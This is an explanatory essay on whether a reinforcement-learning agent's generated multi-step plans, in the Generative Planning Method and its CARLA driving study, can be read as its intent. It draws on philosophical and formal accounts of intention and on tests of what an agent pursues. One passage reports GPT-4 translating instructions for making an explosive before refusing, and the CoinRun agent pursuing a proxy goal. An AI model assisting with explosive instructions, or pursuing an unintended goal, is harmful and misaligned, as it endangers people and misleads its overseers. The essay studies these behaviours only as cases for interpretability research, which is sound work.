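# Whether the multi-step plans of a reinforcement-learning agent can be read as statements of its intent

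## What a plan is, what intent is, and how one could reveal the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from rewards, without being shown the correct moves. The agent tries actions, receives numbers that score the results, and adjusts itself so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, move robot arms and steer simulated cars.

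Most reinforcement-learning agents output one action at a time, and an observer can learn little from that action about what the agent is trying to do. Some agents instead output a sequence of future actions. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Yu, 2022) describes one such agent, the Generative Planning Method, and says that its sequence can be "interpreted as the intent of the agent". Whether that is true depends on the meaning of intent, which philosophers and computer scientists have defined in several ways. A sequence of actions might be good evidence of intent under one definition and poor evidence under another.

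### One action at a time

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, which for a car includes its position and speed, the lanes, and the other traffic. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle together with an amount of braking, then receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and arrives in a new state. A human designer writes the reward rule, which might add one point for every ten metres of progress and subtract a hundred for a collision.

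A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Since nobody knows the return in advance, the agent also learns a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high estimated value.

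The policy turns camera readings into a steering angle, and the value function turns camera readings and a steering angle into an expected score. Neither has to contain a destination or anything else that looks like an aim.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction and its policy outputs two degrees of left steering and light braking. The car may be starting a left turn, but it could also be steering around a parked van before going straight on, or swinging wide for a tight right turn. The next command, a tenth of a second later, is no more informative. Now suppose the car also displays its planned positions for the next two seconds as a line, which bends into the side road on the left. If the line is reliable, an observer can rule out the other two explanations.

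*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates models whose full calculations a person can follow from models where a person can understand only the predictions. The car with the screen belongs to the second group, because an observer can now read its output but the network that produced it is as opaque as before. The paper adds that interpretability does not by itself create trust, but lets people decide whether to trust. For the car, that decision depends on how the line relates to what the car later does, and why.

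### Plans, with eyes open or shut

A plan is a sequence of future actions or positions that an agent outputs at one moment, written $\tau = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+L-1}]$, where the plan length $L$ is the number of steps. For a car, a plan made of actions is a list of steering angles and pedal pressures, and a reader has to know how the car handles to work out where it leads. If the plan is made of positions instead, a reader can see the path at a glance, but the path depends on an assumption about how the car and road will respond.

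A plan contains much less than a policy. The policy specifies an action for every state the car could meet, including the one in which a cyclist appears from behind the van. The plan is a single sequence of future steps with no branches, so it doesn't include a response to the cyclist.

How much that matters depends on how the agent uses its plan. In open-loop control, the agent carries out a sequence of actions without using observations made along the way, like a person who looks once across a room, shuts their eyes and walks to the door. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action after seeing the latest observation, like a person who walks with their eyes open. Both people would take the same path if the room were empty.

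An agent that outputs plans can still act in a closed loop by replanning, which means replacing the rest of its current plan with a newly generated one. In model-predictive control, the most thorough version, the agent plans a whole sequence, executes the first action, discards the rest, and plans again at the next step. If such an agent produces a twenty-step plan, it executes only the first step from that plan. It may still take the other nineteen steps, because the next plan may well repeat them, but the current plan does not commit it to them. In intermediate arrangements, the agent keeps its old plan by default and switches only when a new one looks sufficiently better.

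### What intent could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention. A person can intend to do something in the future (finish an article by the end of the month), act with a further intention (type in order to write the first sentence), or do something intentionally (type these words, as opposed to leaning on the keyboard). Philosophers have long tried to show that these are one thing, but for a machine that outputs plans it is more useful to keep the first two apart. A plan is about the future, so it is natural to compare it with an intention for the future. Yet someone who asks what the car is trying to do usually wants to know the intention with which it acts, that is, what the left turn is for.

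The best-known account of intentions for the future is the philosopher Michael Bratman's, which treats them as elements of partial plans of action (Bratman 1987). In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for forming such intentions instead of leaving every decision until the time to act. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to settle some matters in advance, when there may be more time to think. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

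Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on it, he has to work out how to get to the airport, and his intentions limit the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has planned to meet an old friend then, but he can still take a taxi or a bus afterwards, weighing speed against cost. This planning doesn't work if he reconsiders the flight every hour. Prior intentions can therefore be revised, but the default is to leave them alone, and Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention".

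Bratman holds that a person must reconsider an intention on coming to believe that the intended act is impossible, but not on finding one more reason in its favour. Other cases fall in between, such as arriving at the theatre to discover that tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. A fresh deliberation might favour the quartet, but it can still be reasonable to go to the play, because the gain from switching would be too small to justify thinking it all through again. Bratman contrasts this with the view of Donald Davidson, who likened a present intention about the future to "an interim report" on what currently seems best, which a person has no reason to stick to once their view of the situation changes.

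An agent that discards its plan and generates another at every step is issuing interim reports in Davidson's sense. It also lacks one of Bratman's reasons for keeping a plan. If a network produces a new plan at every step anyway, with the same small amount of computation each time, sticking to the old one saves no deliberation, and coordination is the only remaining reason to keep it. An observer therefore cannot infer such an agent's commitment from the existence of a plan and has to establish it separately. The car's plan also differs from Bratman's plans, which fix the end early and leave the details for later. It specifies every detail for two seconds but not the destination.

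Computer scientists turned this philosophy into logic. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. According to the 1994 summary *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a persistent goal if it has the goal that some condition will become true, believes that the condition is not true yet, and will not give up the goal before believing either that it has achieved the condition or that it never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action, believing beforehand that it was about to do it. In this basic form the logic is stricter than Bratman's account, because an agent that intends to go to the theatre may not drop the goal just because tickets have become more expensive. The logic's appeal is that it gives an observer a short list of acceptable reasons for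 dropping a goal.

Other philosophers connect intention with belief. People express intentions in the same words as predictions ("I am going to turn left"), and "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. On some theories, intending to do something is partly believing that you will do it. But a person can have the intention without the belief, or the belief without the intention. A forgetful man may intend to post his bills on the way to work without believing that he will. He may also be convinced that he is about to trip over a step without intending to. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, distinguished intention from prediction by where the mistake lies. When a forecast fails, the forecast was wrong, but when someone fails to do what he intended, and no false belief about the means is to blame, the mistake is in his performance and not in his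 judgement.

### Intention as a reason for choosing

None of this yet answers what the left turn is for. For that, a different group of definitions asks what an agent's choice depends on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple thought: an agent who does $a$ intends an outcome if it would not have done $a$ had $a$ made no difference to that outcome. They object to Cohen and Levesque's logic that it can express neither how much an agent values things nor what would have happened otherwise, and their own definition needs both. Slightly simplified, an agent intends to affect a set of outcomes $O$ by doing $a$ if

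$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a]$$

and no smaller set will do. Here $u$ is utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent; in reinforcement learning the return plays this part. The left side is what the agent expects from the action it took. The right side is what it could expect from the best alternative if somebody handed it the outcomes $O$ for free. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent has no reason left to do $a$, so $O$ was the point of doing it.

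In the car example, with invented numbers, reaching the side road is worth 10, turning subtracts 1, and driving straight on is worth 0, so the car turns, with an expected value of 9. If the car were guaranteed to reach the side road whatever it did, driving straight on would be worth 10 and it would no longer turn, so it intended to reach the side road. The turn also takes the car past a bakery. If it were guaranteed to pass the bakery whatever it did, driving straight on would still be worth 0 and it would still turn, so passing the bakery was a side effect.

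The requirement that no smaller set will do keeps side effects from being counted along with real reasons. The test uses sets because an agent may have two reasons, each sufficient alone. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb and would profit equally from Rufus's death and from Sibella's. If either death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so under a test that took outcomes one at a time, he would count as intending neither.

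Intent also depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is therefore relative to a model, and that people may disagree about which model is right. Likewise, the car intends to get through the junction if the alternative is standing still, and to take the side road if the alternative is driving straight on.

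Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea but correct some of its consequences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system that profits when a user keeps watching, and profits most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The older definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep, which the system cannot influence. Under the new definition, an agent intends an outcome in given circumstances if another course of action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome. This excludes outcomes the agent cannot influence but includes the means to its ends. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, since it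 would skip that step if the beans were already there.

They also derive a test that needs no access to the agent's utilities or beliefs. The tester fixes the outcome in the environment and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the definition when the agent behaves optimally under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

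Their example from reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, at least on its own, its reason for running right. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places does change course when the coin is put in front of it, so by the same test it intends to get the coin.

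These definitions don't mention plans. The CoinRun agents output one action at a time, yet Ward and colleagues can still ask what they intend. The path on the car's screen includes the side road, the bakery and the far side of the junction, but it doesn't show which of them the choice depended on. Ward and colleagues also claim to cover commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy commits its future decisions. This is true in the limited sense that a trained policy stays fixed. But a fixed policy can generate a different plan at every step, and Bratman's question is about the plan.

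### Three readings of the line on the screen

So an observer at the junction who takes the line as a sign of intent could mean any of three things, each of which can be false even if the other two are true.

On the forecast reading, the plan predicts what the agent will do, and actions that differ from the plan refute it. To check the prediction, one can save the plan and compare each step with the one the agent takes at that moment. The first step should not count, because the agent takes it straight from the plan. If the plan is a sequence of actions and the agent runs open-loop, the later steps are guaranteed to match too. The check is therefore informative only for the later steps of an agent that is free to replan. Accuracy on those steps will be a matter of degree, but the plan should do better than the crude guess that the car will carry on as it is going.

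The commitment reading takes the plan as something the agent will keep to unless it has reason to change. If a cyclist rides out and the car stops, the plan has failed as a forecast, but the car had a reason to stop and so hasn't broken a commitment. Plans dropped without cause, when the agent has since observed only what it had allowed for, would refute this reading. Cohen and Levesque are strict about what counts as a cause, while Bratman is more lenient. Persistence alone is weak evidence of commitment. An agent that plans from scratch at every step will keep arriving at the same plan as long as nothing unexpected happens, and its forecasts will be excellent, even though it isn't committed to anything. Bratman's theatre-goer example suggests that a better sign of commitment is the agent keeping its old plan when fresh planning would have picked something slightly better.

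An agent can also be committed to its plan and still forecast badly. For example, a car that keeps trying to follow its planned path on an icy road will not reach the positions it predicted.

On the goal reading, the plan is evidence of the outcome the agent pursues. Watching the agent follow its plan is not enough to identify that outcome. If the side road leads to a depot and is also the quieter street, a car heading for the depot and a car that is only avoiding traffic may draw the same line and follow it exactly. If the first CoinRun agent had drawn its path, the path would have led to the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. To tell the possible goals apart, someone has to change the environment, by moving the traffic or the coin. Behaviour that the supposed goal does not explain then refutes the reading, as when the car drives past the depot turning because the main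 road is now empty.

Such a change can affect more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user mentioned C-4. Another possibility they allow is that it had recognised the text, and the mention tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A naive use of the test would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A road closure could similarly confuse a car that has never encountered a barrier, and its behaviour would then be poor evidence about its goal. The CoinRun result is stronger evidence because the agent kept its skill in the altered levels and still ran past the coin.

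## How the Generative Planning Method makes plans, and what its authors showed

Zhang and colleagues developed the Generative Planning Method (GPM) to help an agent explore, which means trying behaviour whose results it cannot yet predict. They present readable plans as an added benefit, and many of their design choices make sense only with exploration in mind.

An ordinary agent explores by adding a little random noise to each action independently, so much of the noise cancels out. If an agent on a line moves left or right at random, the chance that ten moves in a row go the same way is 1 in 512. Such an agent jitters around its starting point and may take a very long time to find a reward that it can reach only by moving steadily in one direction.

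One popular remedy is action repeat, in which the agent holds an action for several steps. This works well on many tasks, but the shape of the movement never changes. A car that holds its steering wheel to the left goes round in a circle, whereas a lane change requires a turn to the left and then one to the right. Model-based planning can produce any shape, because the agent uses a model of its environment to predict where different action sequences lead and picks the best. But the agent has to be given a model or learn one, and the search takes a lot of computation at every step.

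GPM is a compromise between the two. A neural network, the plan generator, outputs a whole sequence of actions in a single pass, without searching through a model. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe this as moving the computationally heavy optimisation into training. During training, the generator learns which sequences tend to score well in which situations.

### One random draw, then a fixed continuation

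At each step the generator compresses the observation $s_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t$. From these it computes the first action, and then the remaining actions one after another:

$$a_t = \mu(z_t) + \sigma(z_t)\, n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

$$a_{t+i} = a_{t+i-1} + g(h_{t+i},\, a_{t+i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, L-1$$

In the first line, $\mu$ is the average first action for this situation, $n$ is a random number from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets how far $n$ can move the action from that average. In the second line, $h$ is the memory of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The memory starts from $z_t$ and takes in each planned action in turn. The function $g$, also a neural network, calculates how much the next action should differ from the last one.

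The random number appears only in the first line. Every later action is computed from the first action and the observation, so if the noise pushes the first action to the left, the agent gets a complete plan that begins by going left. This makes the exploration coherent. It also means that the plan uses no new observations, so the last action of a twenty-step plan depends on what the agent observed at the start and on the nineteen actions before it.

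Adding the previous action in the second line is a skip-connection, a shortcut that carries a number past part of a network unchanged. If the designers initialize $g$ so that its outputs are close to zero, each action almost equals the one before. A first steering angle of 2 degrees might be followed by 2.01, 2.00 and 1.98. The untrained generator therefore behaves much like action repeat, and training changes $g$ wherever a plan with a different shape earns more reward.

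### Training the generator for value

To train the generator, Zhang and colleagues need a score for whole sequences, so they extend the value function from single actions to plans. The plan value is the estimated total reward from carrying out a given plan and then following the policy. For a sub-plan $\tau_l$, which consists of the first $l$ actions of a plan, it is

$$Q(s_t, \tau_l) = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_{t+l} + \gamma^{l}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+l}, \tau')\big]$$

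where $s_{t+l}$ is the state after the last of these actions and $\tau'$ is the plan that the generator would produce there. If two planned steps earn one point each, the agent can expect 50 points from then on, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the plan value is $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 \times 50$, or about 51. A second recurrent network estimates these values. It takes in the state and then the planned actions one at a time, and after each action it outputs the value of the plan up to that point.

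This value network learns from a log of the agent's past experience. The training program picks a random moment in the log and takes the next $l$ actions, where $l$ is a random whole number between 1 and $L$. It then adjusts the network towards a target, which is the sum of the logged rewards for those actions and an estimate of later rewards from a slowly updated copy of the same network. The actions may start partway through one plan and end partway through another, so the network learns partly from sequences that the generator never output as a single plan, which can bias the values.

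The generator then learns from the value network. It outputs a plan for a state from the log, the program again draws a random length, and it adjusts the generator to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,l \sim U(1,L)}\big[\,Q(s, \tau_l)\,\big]$$

where $U(1,L)$ means that every length from 1 to $L$ is equally likely. Scoring sub-plans has a practical purpose. The agent may drop a plan at any point, so the part it has carried out by then should be worth something on its own.

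But the actions in a plan do not get equal training. The $k$-th action affects the score only if the random length is at least $k$, which happens with probability $(L-k+1)/L$. With $L = 20$, the first action affects every sampled objective, the tenth affects 11 in 20 on average, and the last affects only 1 in 20. Training for the value network uses lengths sampled in the same way, so it rarely includes complete plans either.

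This is a problem for anyone who looks at the end of a plan to find out where the agent is going. The problem is probably smaller than it looks from the fraction, because the same network produces every action after the first and gets some training from every sub-plan of two or more actions. For driving, Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which the generator outputs only a few anchor points and the program joins them with straight lines. With four evenly spaced anchors, the last one would help determine the final five positions and would enter 5 in 20 of the objectives.

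A more basic limitation is that neither network's objective includes how accurately a plan predicts the agent's actions, so training does not penalise the generator when the agent departs from the plan. If GPM's plans are good forecasts, much of the reason must be that the agent carries them out, which depends on the rule for when to keep a plan.

### Keeping a plan or switching

At every step the agent has two candidate plans. The old plan is what remains of the sequence it was following, and the new plan comes fresh from the generator. If nothing remains of the old plan, the agent takes the new one. Otherwise the value network scores both, counting only as many actions of the new plan as the old one has left. Writing $\Delta$ for the value of the new plan minus the value of the old, the agent switches with probability

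$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\varepsilon} + e^{\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\varepsilon - \Delta}}$$

The number $\varepsilon$, which is never negative, tilts the choice towards the old plan. (In the terms of the paper, $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ are the logits, or unnormalised scores, of the two options.) With $\varepsilon = 1$, the rule works out as follows:

| Value of new plan minus value of old | Chance of switching during training | At test time |
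|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | keep |
| 0 | 0.27 | keep |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | keep |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | switch |
| 3 | 0.88 | switch |

If the two plans are always equally good, the second row applies at every step. The agent would take the first action of a new plan at once, but would reach the tenth only if it kept the plan at nine checks in a row. The probability of that is $0.73^9$, or about 0.06. On average, the agent would carry out fewer than four actions of a plan before replacing it. The new plan might well lead the same way, but an observer could not count on seeing many of the original twenty steps.

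During training, the program raises $\varepsilon$ if the agent has been dropping plans sooner than a target number of steps, and lowers it if the agent has been keeping them longer. Zhang and colleagues set the target at half the plan length, which is ten steps for a twenty-step plan. If old and new plans were always equally good, an average of ten steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.4. The chance of switching would then be about 0.08 per step, and the agent would reach a plan's tenth action with probability 0.46. The researchers therefore largely chose how long the agent keeps a plan during training, so it isn't a sign of how much the plan matters to the agent.

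During training, the agent fits the commitment reading badly because a random draw sometimes makes it drop a plan for one that is no better, or even worse. At test time, Zhang and colleagues remove the randomness. The generator uses the average first action, and the agent switches plans only if the gain in value exceeds $\varepsilon$. It therefore keeps its current plan when the alternative is only slightly better, as Bratman's theatre-goer does when he goes to the play after all.

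This is a fairly substantial form of commitment, though it saves the agent no deliberation, because the agent has already generated and scored the alternative. The benefit is coordination, which in GPM is meant to help the agent explore well during training.

### Results on the benchmark tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on one driving task and 11 tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The Gym tasks include swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs, and pushing or lifting an object with a robot arm.

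They compared GPM with seven other methods. The simplest was soft actor-critic, a standard method that outputs one action at a time and adds noise at each step. Four others repeat actions, one for a random time, one for a fixed number of steps, one for a time the agent predicts, and one until a learned rule ends the repetition. The remaining two were Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model, and a method that rewards the agent for curiosity. GPM needed less experience than the others on some tasks, and its final performance matched or exceeded theirs.

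These are good results for a learning algorithm, but the plans were very short. They had only three actions on ten of the eleven Gym tasks, and ten actions on the other, MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

In further experiments, changing the plan length made little difference to performance when the agent aimed to keep each plan for 1.5 steps, and changing that target made little difference when plans had five actions. Zhang and colleagues also found that a variant that adopts a new plan at every step, as in model-predictive control, was less suitable for exploration because it doesn't use the coordination between one planned action and the next. That supports having the agent keep plans while it is learning. It doesn't settle whether a trained agent performs better by keeping its plans, which is the question that would matter to an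 observer.

The variant most relevant to reading plans as forecasts instead carries out every plan to the end before generating another, so it acts open-loop, without using new observations, for the length of the plan. Its performance stayed steady over a wide range of plan lengths, while fixed action repeat, under the same conditions, became much worse at landing the spacecraft as the repetitions grew longer. So the later actions in GPM's plans are not just filler after the first action, but good enough to carry out without new observations.

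*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner that does learn through search. The agent planned eight steps ahead on a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, and it could carry out several actions before replanning with little loss in success rate. But both experiments measure task success, and an agent can succeed even if its plans are lists of numbers nobody can interpret.

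### The driving study

The claim about intent rests on the twelfth task, which Zhang and colleagues ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a town of about 410 by 344 metres with crossroads and T-junctions, and added 20 other vehicles and 20 pedestrians. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random starting position and destination for the car, and a route planner connects the two.

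Twenty times a second, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from a camera at the front of the car. It also receives the car's velocity, acceleration and rotation, a compass reading, the agent's own previous action, the position of the destination, and eight points along the route that range from 1 to 3,000 metres from the car.

Each of the agent's actions is a setpoint, a position on the ground up to 20 metres to either side of the car and up to 20 metres ahead or behind. The simulator first shortens the distance to the setpoint by three metres, and treats any setpoint closer than that as the car's present position. This makes braking a larger share of the possible actions. A conventional controller then calculates a direction and speed from the adjusted setpoint and operates the throttle, steering, brake and reverse gear accordingly.

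A plan consists of twenty setpoints. As the car moves, the program recalculates the remaining setpoints relative to the car's new position, so that they stay at the same places on the road. A plan for a right turn therefore remains a plan for that turn while the car drives into it.

The reward is mainly the distance travelled along the route. Stopping within five metres of the destination earns 100 points. The agent loses half of what it has earned so far in the episode for a collision and 30 per cent for running a red light, with each penalty capped at 20 points. After earning 30 points, it would lose 15 for a collision and 9 for a red light. At the start of an episode, when it has earned nothing, it would lose nothing for either.

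GPM learned the driving task faster than the other methods, and its final performance was better than or competitive with theirs. Zhang and colleagues plotted the car's paths in successive batches of 50 episodes. Under soft actor-critic, the area the car explored grew slowly and stayed small. Under GPM, the car moved in definite directions from early on, made reasonable turns after about 100 episodes, and drove routes with several turns after about 150.

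Two further figures show the plans themselves. The first shows many plans from each of five stages of training. At the beginning, the plans point in nearly all directions. Later, more of them point forward, and then shorter plans appear, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as speed adjustments. Longer plans and curved ones for turning come next. By the end, most plans lead forward or into a turn.

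The second figure shows ten moments from one episode, with the plan drawn over an overhead view of the street. The car starts with a roughly straight plan and keeps it for several steps. It then switches to a plan that takes it past a car in front, which it also keeps for a while. Its third plan curves to the right, and it still has this plan in two later frames as it makes the turn. It then switches plans twice more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plans are "interpretable and meaningful" and can communicate the algorithm's intent.

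### How far the pictures support the claim

That conclusion has considerable support. Some other driving systems output planned paths because engineers trained them on labelled examples of paths. GPM learned to produce plans that look like driving without such labels, from a reward for progress along the route. The pictures from the start of training serve as a rough control, since the same network and drawing method produced lines in every direction before the network had learned anything. The later change in direction and curvature must therefore come from learning. The episode also shows the agent keeping plans over many steps rather than discarding them at once.

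But the evidence is entirely visual. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether people can understand the plans or measuring how often the car followed them. Other researchers have tested people's understanding of agents. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) had people work out the outputs of driving policies, and *ReShap* (2026) asked them to infer an agent's next action.

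*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see in inkblots what they are disposed to see. It recommends testing specific hypotheses that could turn out false, quantifying where possible, and doing research with users. The ten frames are open to this objection because they come from one episode and their captions describe the plans with the outcome already known. A reader who learns that the car turned right will easily see a right turn in the line. Hiding the later frames and asking people where the car was about to go would be a better test.

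The view from above also makes the plans harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues point out that they used it only for visualisation and that the agent has just its small front camera. When the line bends past another car, a reader sees that car clearly and naturally concludes that the agent is overtaking it. That may be right, but the plan might also have bent there on an empty street, for example because the route did, and we can't tell which from the picture. Removing the other car and generating the plan again would help settle the question.

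The plans are neat partly because of the method's design. For driving, the researchers changed the continuation formula so that the generator initially extends the line at a constant rate. If two successive setpoints lie 5 and 5.5 metres ahead, the next will lie about 6 metres ahead unless the network has learned to put it elsewhere. They also penalised abrupt changes in the plan's shape during training, as measured by the largest value of its third derivative, and joined anchor points with straight lines. Even a network that had learned nothing about driving would therefore draw neat lines, so neatness is weak evidence that a plan expresses an aim. The direction and length of the lines are better evidence, because they changed with training.

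A plan of twenty decisions, at twenty per second, covers one second of control. The time limit for an episode is based on an average speed of at least 5 metres per second, and at that speed the car travels about its own length in a second. But a setpoint can lie up to 20 metres away along each axis, so the line on the picture may extend much further than the car will travel in that second.

This happens because the controller steers towards each setpoint, which determines the car's direction and speed, but the car need not reach it before the next one takes over. At 5 metres per second, the car covers 25 centimetres in the twentieth of a second between decisions, so it will still be far from a setpoint 10 metres ahead when the next decision is made. A reader who took the end of the line as the car's position one second from now could therefore be badly wrong, even if the agent carried out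 all twenty steps.

A fair test of whether plans forecast the agent's behavior would compare the planned setpoints with those the agent sends to the controller after switching plans. If the new plan usually continues roughly as the old one would have, the old plan was a good forecast despite the switch. The ten-frame figure includes several switches, but it would take many episodes to establish how often the plans agree.

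The plans are less informative when read as statements of the agent's goal. The agent receives its destination and route as inputs, and anyone who can display the plan can display those too. When the plan curved to the right in the example, the next points on the route presumably already lay round the corner. The plan does show how the agent is about to follow the route, for example by swinging out early or by passing a slower car where another agent would brake behind it. This is useful for a passenger to know and could reasonably be called the agent's intent for the next moment, but it describes a manoeuvre and gives no information about a hidden goal.

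A test in which the inputs conflict would be more informative. Suppose the route points lead to the right while the destination lies to the left. A plan that curved right would suggest that the agent follows the points and pays little attention to the destination. That would not be surprising, since most of the reward comes from distance along the route. In ordinary episodes the points lead to the destination, so the plans look the same whichever input the agent follows.

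### Why a driving plan is easier to read than a walking plan

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues make the claim about intent for multi-step plans in general, but they illustrate it only with driving, where a plan is a series of positions that a person can lay over a map. On the Gym tasks, a plan is a series of low-level actions. For the two-legged walker, it consists of three sets of commands to the motors in the robot's joints. A reader would have to know the robot's posture and work out what the commands will do to it to learn anything about the robot's aims. For the spacecraft, the plan lists engine settings, and the same burst could slow a fall or begin a climb, depending on how the craft is moving.

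To show the agent's behaviour on the pendulum, Zhang and colleagues plot the pendulum's positions and speeds rather than the agent's plans, which suggests that the plans would show it less clearly. The robot arm is an intermediate case. Its actions are small movements of the gripper, which a person can picture, but three of them move it only a short distance.

The driving plans are thus readable in large part because engineers chose setpoints as actions and put a controller underneath. This complicates the comparison with agents that output one action at a time. In the same simulator, soft actor-critic outputs a single setpoint, which is already an arrow of up to 20 metres from the car towards some place on the road. An observer can read a direction and a rough speed from it. GPM's plan also shows how direction and speed will change over the next second, such as the curve of a turn. Showing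 that plans are more informative would require comparing them with these arrows, but Zhang and colleagues compare them with end-to-end driving systems in general.

Discrete actions might also make plans readable, because each action can have a name, such as "left" or "pick up". GPM as published handles only continuous actions, and Zhang and colleagues left discrete ones to future work. *Generative Proto-Sequence* has since introduced a reinforcement-learning method that outputs variable-length sequences of discrete actions. The method's stated purpose, like GPM's, is to make long tasks easier to learn. A person could read the actions in such a sequence, but would still need to know the starting position to tell where they lead.

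## What theory says about plans as forecasts of behaviour

An agent that replans at every step will always follow its first plan if every action has a single predictable result, the agent's values are exact, and it breaks ties the same way each time. If some continuation after the first step were better than the plan's remaining steps, the agent would have included it in the first plan.

Real agents fall short of all these conditions. Unpredictability matters most because it can make a plan useless as a forecast even when the agent knows the odds exactly and makes no mistakes.

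### A junction with a light

An agent is one step away from a junction. When it arrives, it will see a light that is green or red with equal probability. Turning left earns a reward of 1 on green and 0 on red, turning right earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0.6 either way.

Before it sets off, the agent plans the best sequence of two actions. "Go, left" and "go, right" are each worth 0.5 on average, and "go, wait" is worth 0.6, so it plans to go and then wait. But an agent that plans again at the junction sees the light, turns the correct way and earns 1, so it never waits. Anyone who used its first plan to predict its behaviour would get the second step wrong in every run.

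The general reason is that choosing before the light is known can never be better than choosing afterwards:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{light}, a)\big] = 0.6 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a r(\text{light}, a)\big] = 1$$

The difference of 0.4 is the value of seeing the light. Only an agent that can't see it needs to hedge by waiting. The same could happen on a real road. The best fixed sequence of speeds for passing a parked van might be a crawl, in case somebody steps out, while a car that keeps checking the road would pass at normal speed whenever it was clear.

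The forecast is sometimes better than this. If the light is green 90 per cent of the time, the best fixed plan is "go, left", and the reacting agent turns left in 90 per cent of runs. But the forecast's accuracy jumps when the best plan changes. When the chance of green is 59 per cent, the best plan is still to wait, and the forecast is never right. At 61 per cent, the best plan is "go, left", and the forecast is right in 61 per cent of runs. A reader who sees only the plan cannot tell how close the decision was.

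Committing to the plan would make it an accurate forecast, but the agent would do worse. Switching plans gains only 0.4 here, so under the Generative Planning Method's test-time rule, with a threshold of 1, the agent would wait at the junction as planned, even though it could see a light indicating where to turn.

### What the logs leave out

So far the agent has known the payoffs, but most agents have to learn them from a log of past experience, which introduces a different error. Suppose the log comes from an agent that reacts to the light. That agent turned left only when the light was green, so every "go, left" run in the log earned 1. Averaging the rewards for each sequence therefore gives "go, left" a value of 1. But following the sequence regardless of the light is worth only 0.5, which is less than the value of waiting.

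The Generative Planning Method is also prone to this error, because its value network learns from logged sequences in which the agent may have switched plans partway through because of something it saw. The bias is probably small in ordinary driving, since little changes in the one second that a plan covers. It would be larger where a car has to respond to other people, which is also where a passenger would most want a forecast.

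In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) introduced Q-chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, known in robotics as an action chunk, and the agent carries out the whole sequence before looking again. They argued that their value estimates are unbiased because the value network's input includes exactly the actions that earned the logged rewards. In the junction log, "go, left" is the sequence that earned the 1, but the estimate is still wrong because the network's input doesn't include the light.

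In a later paper, *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li, Park and Levine (2025) state that the estimate is unbiased if the logged actions did not depend on the states the agent met on the way, and they work out how large the bias can be otherwise.

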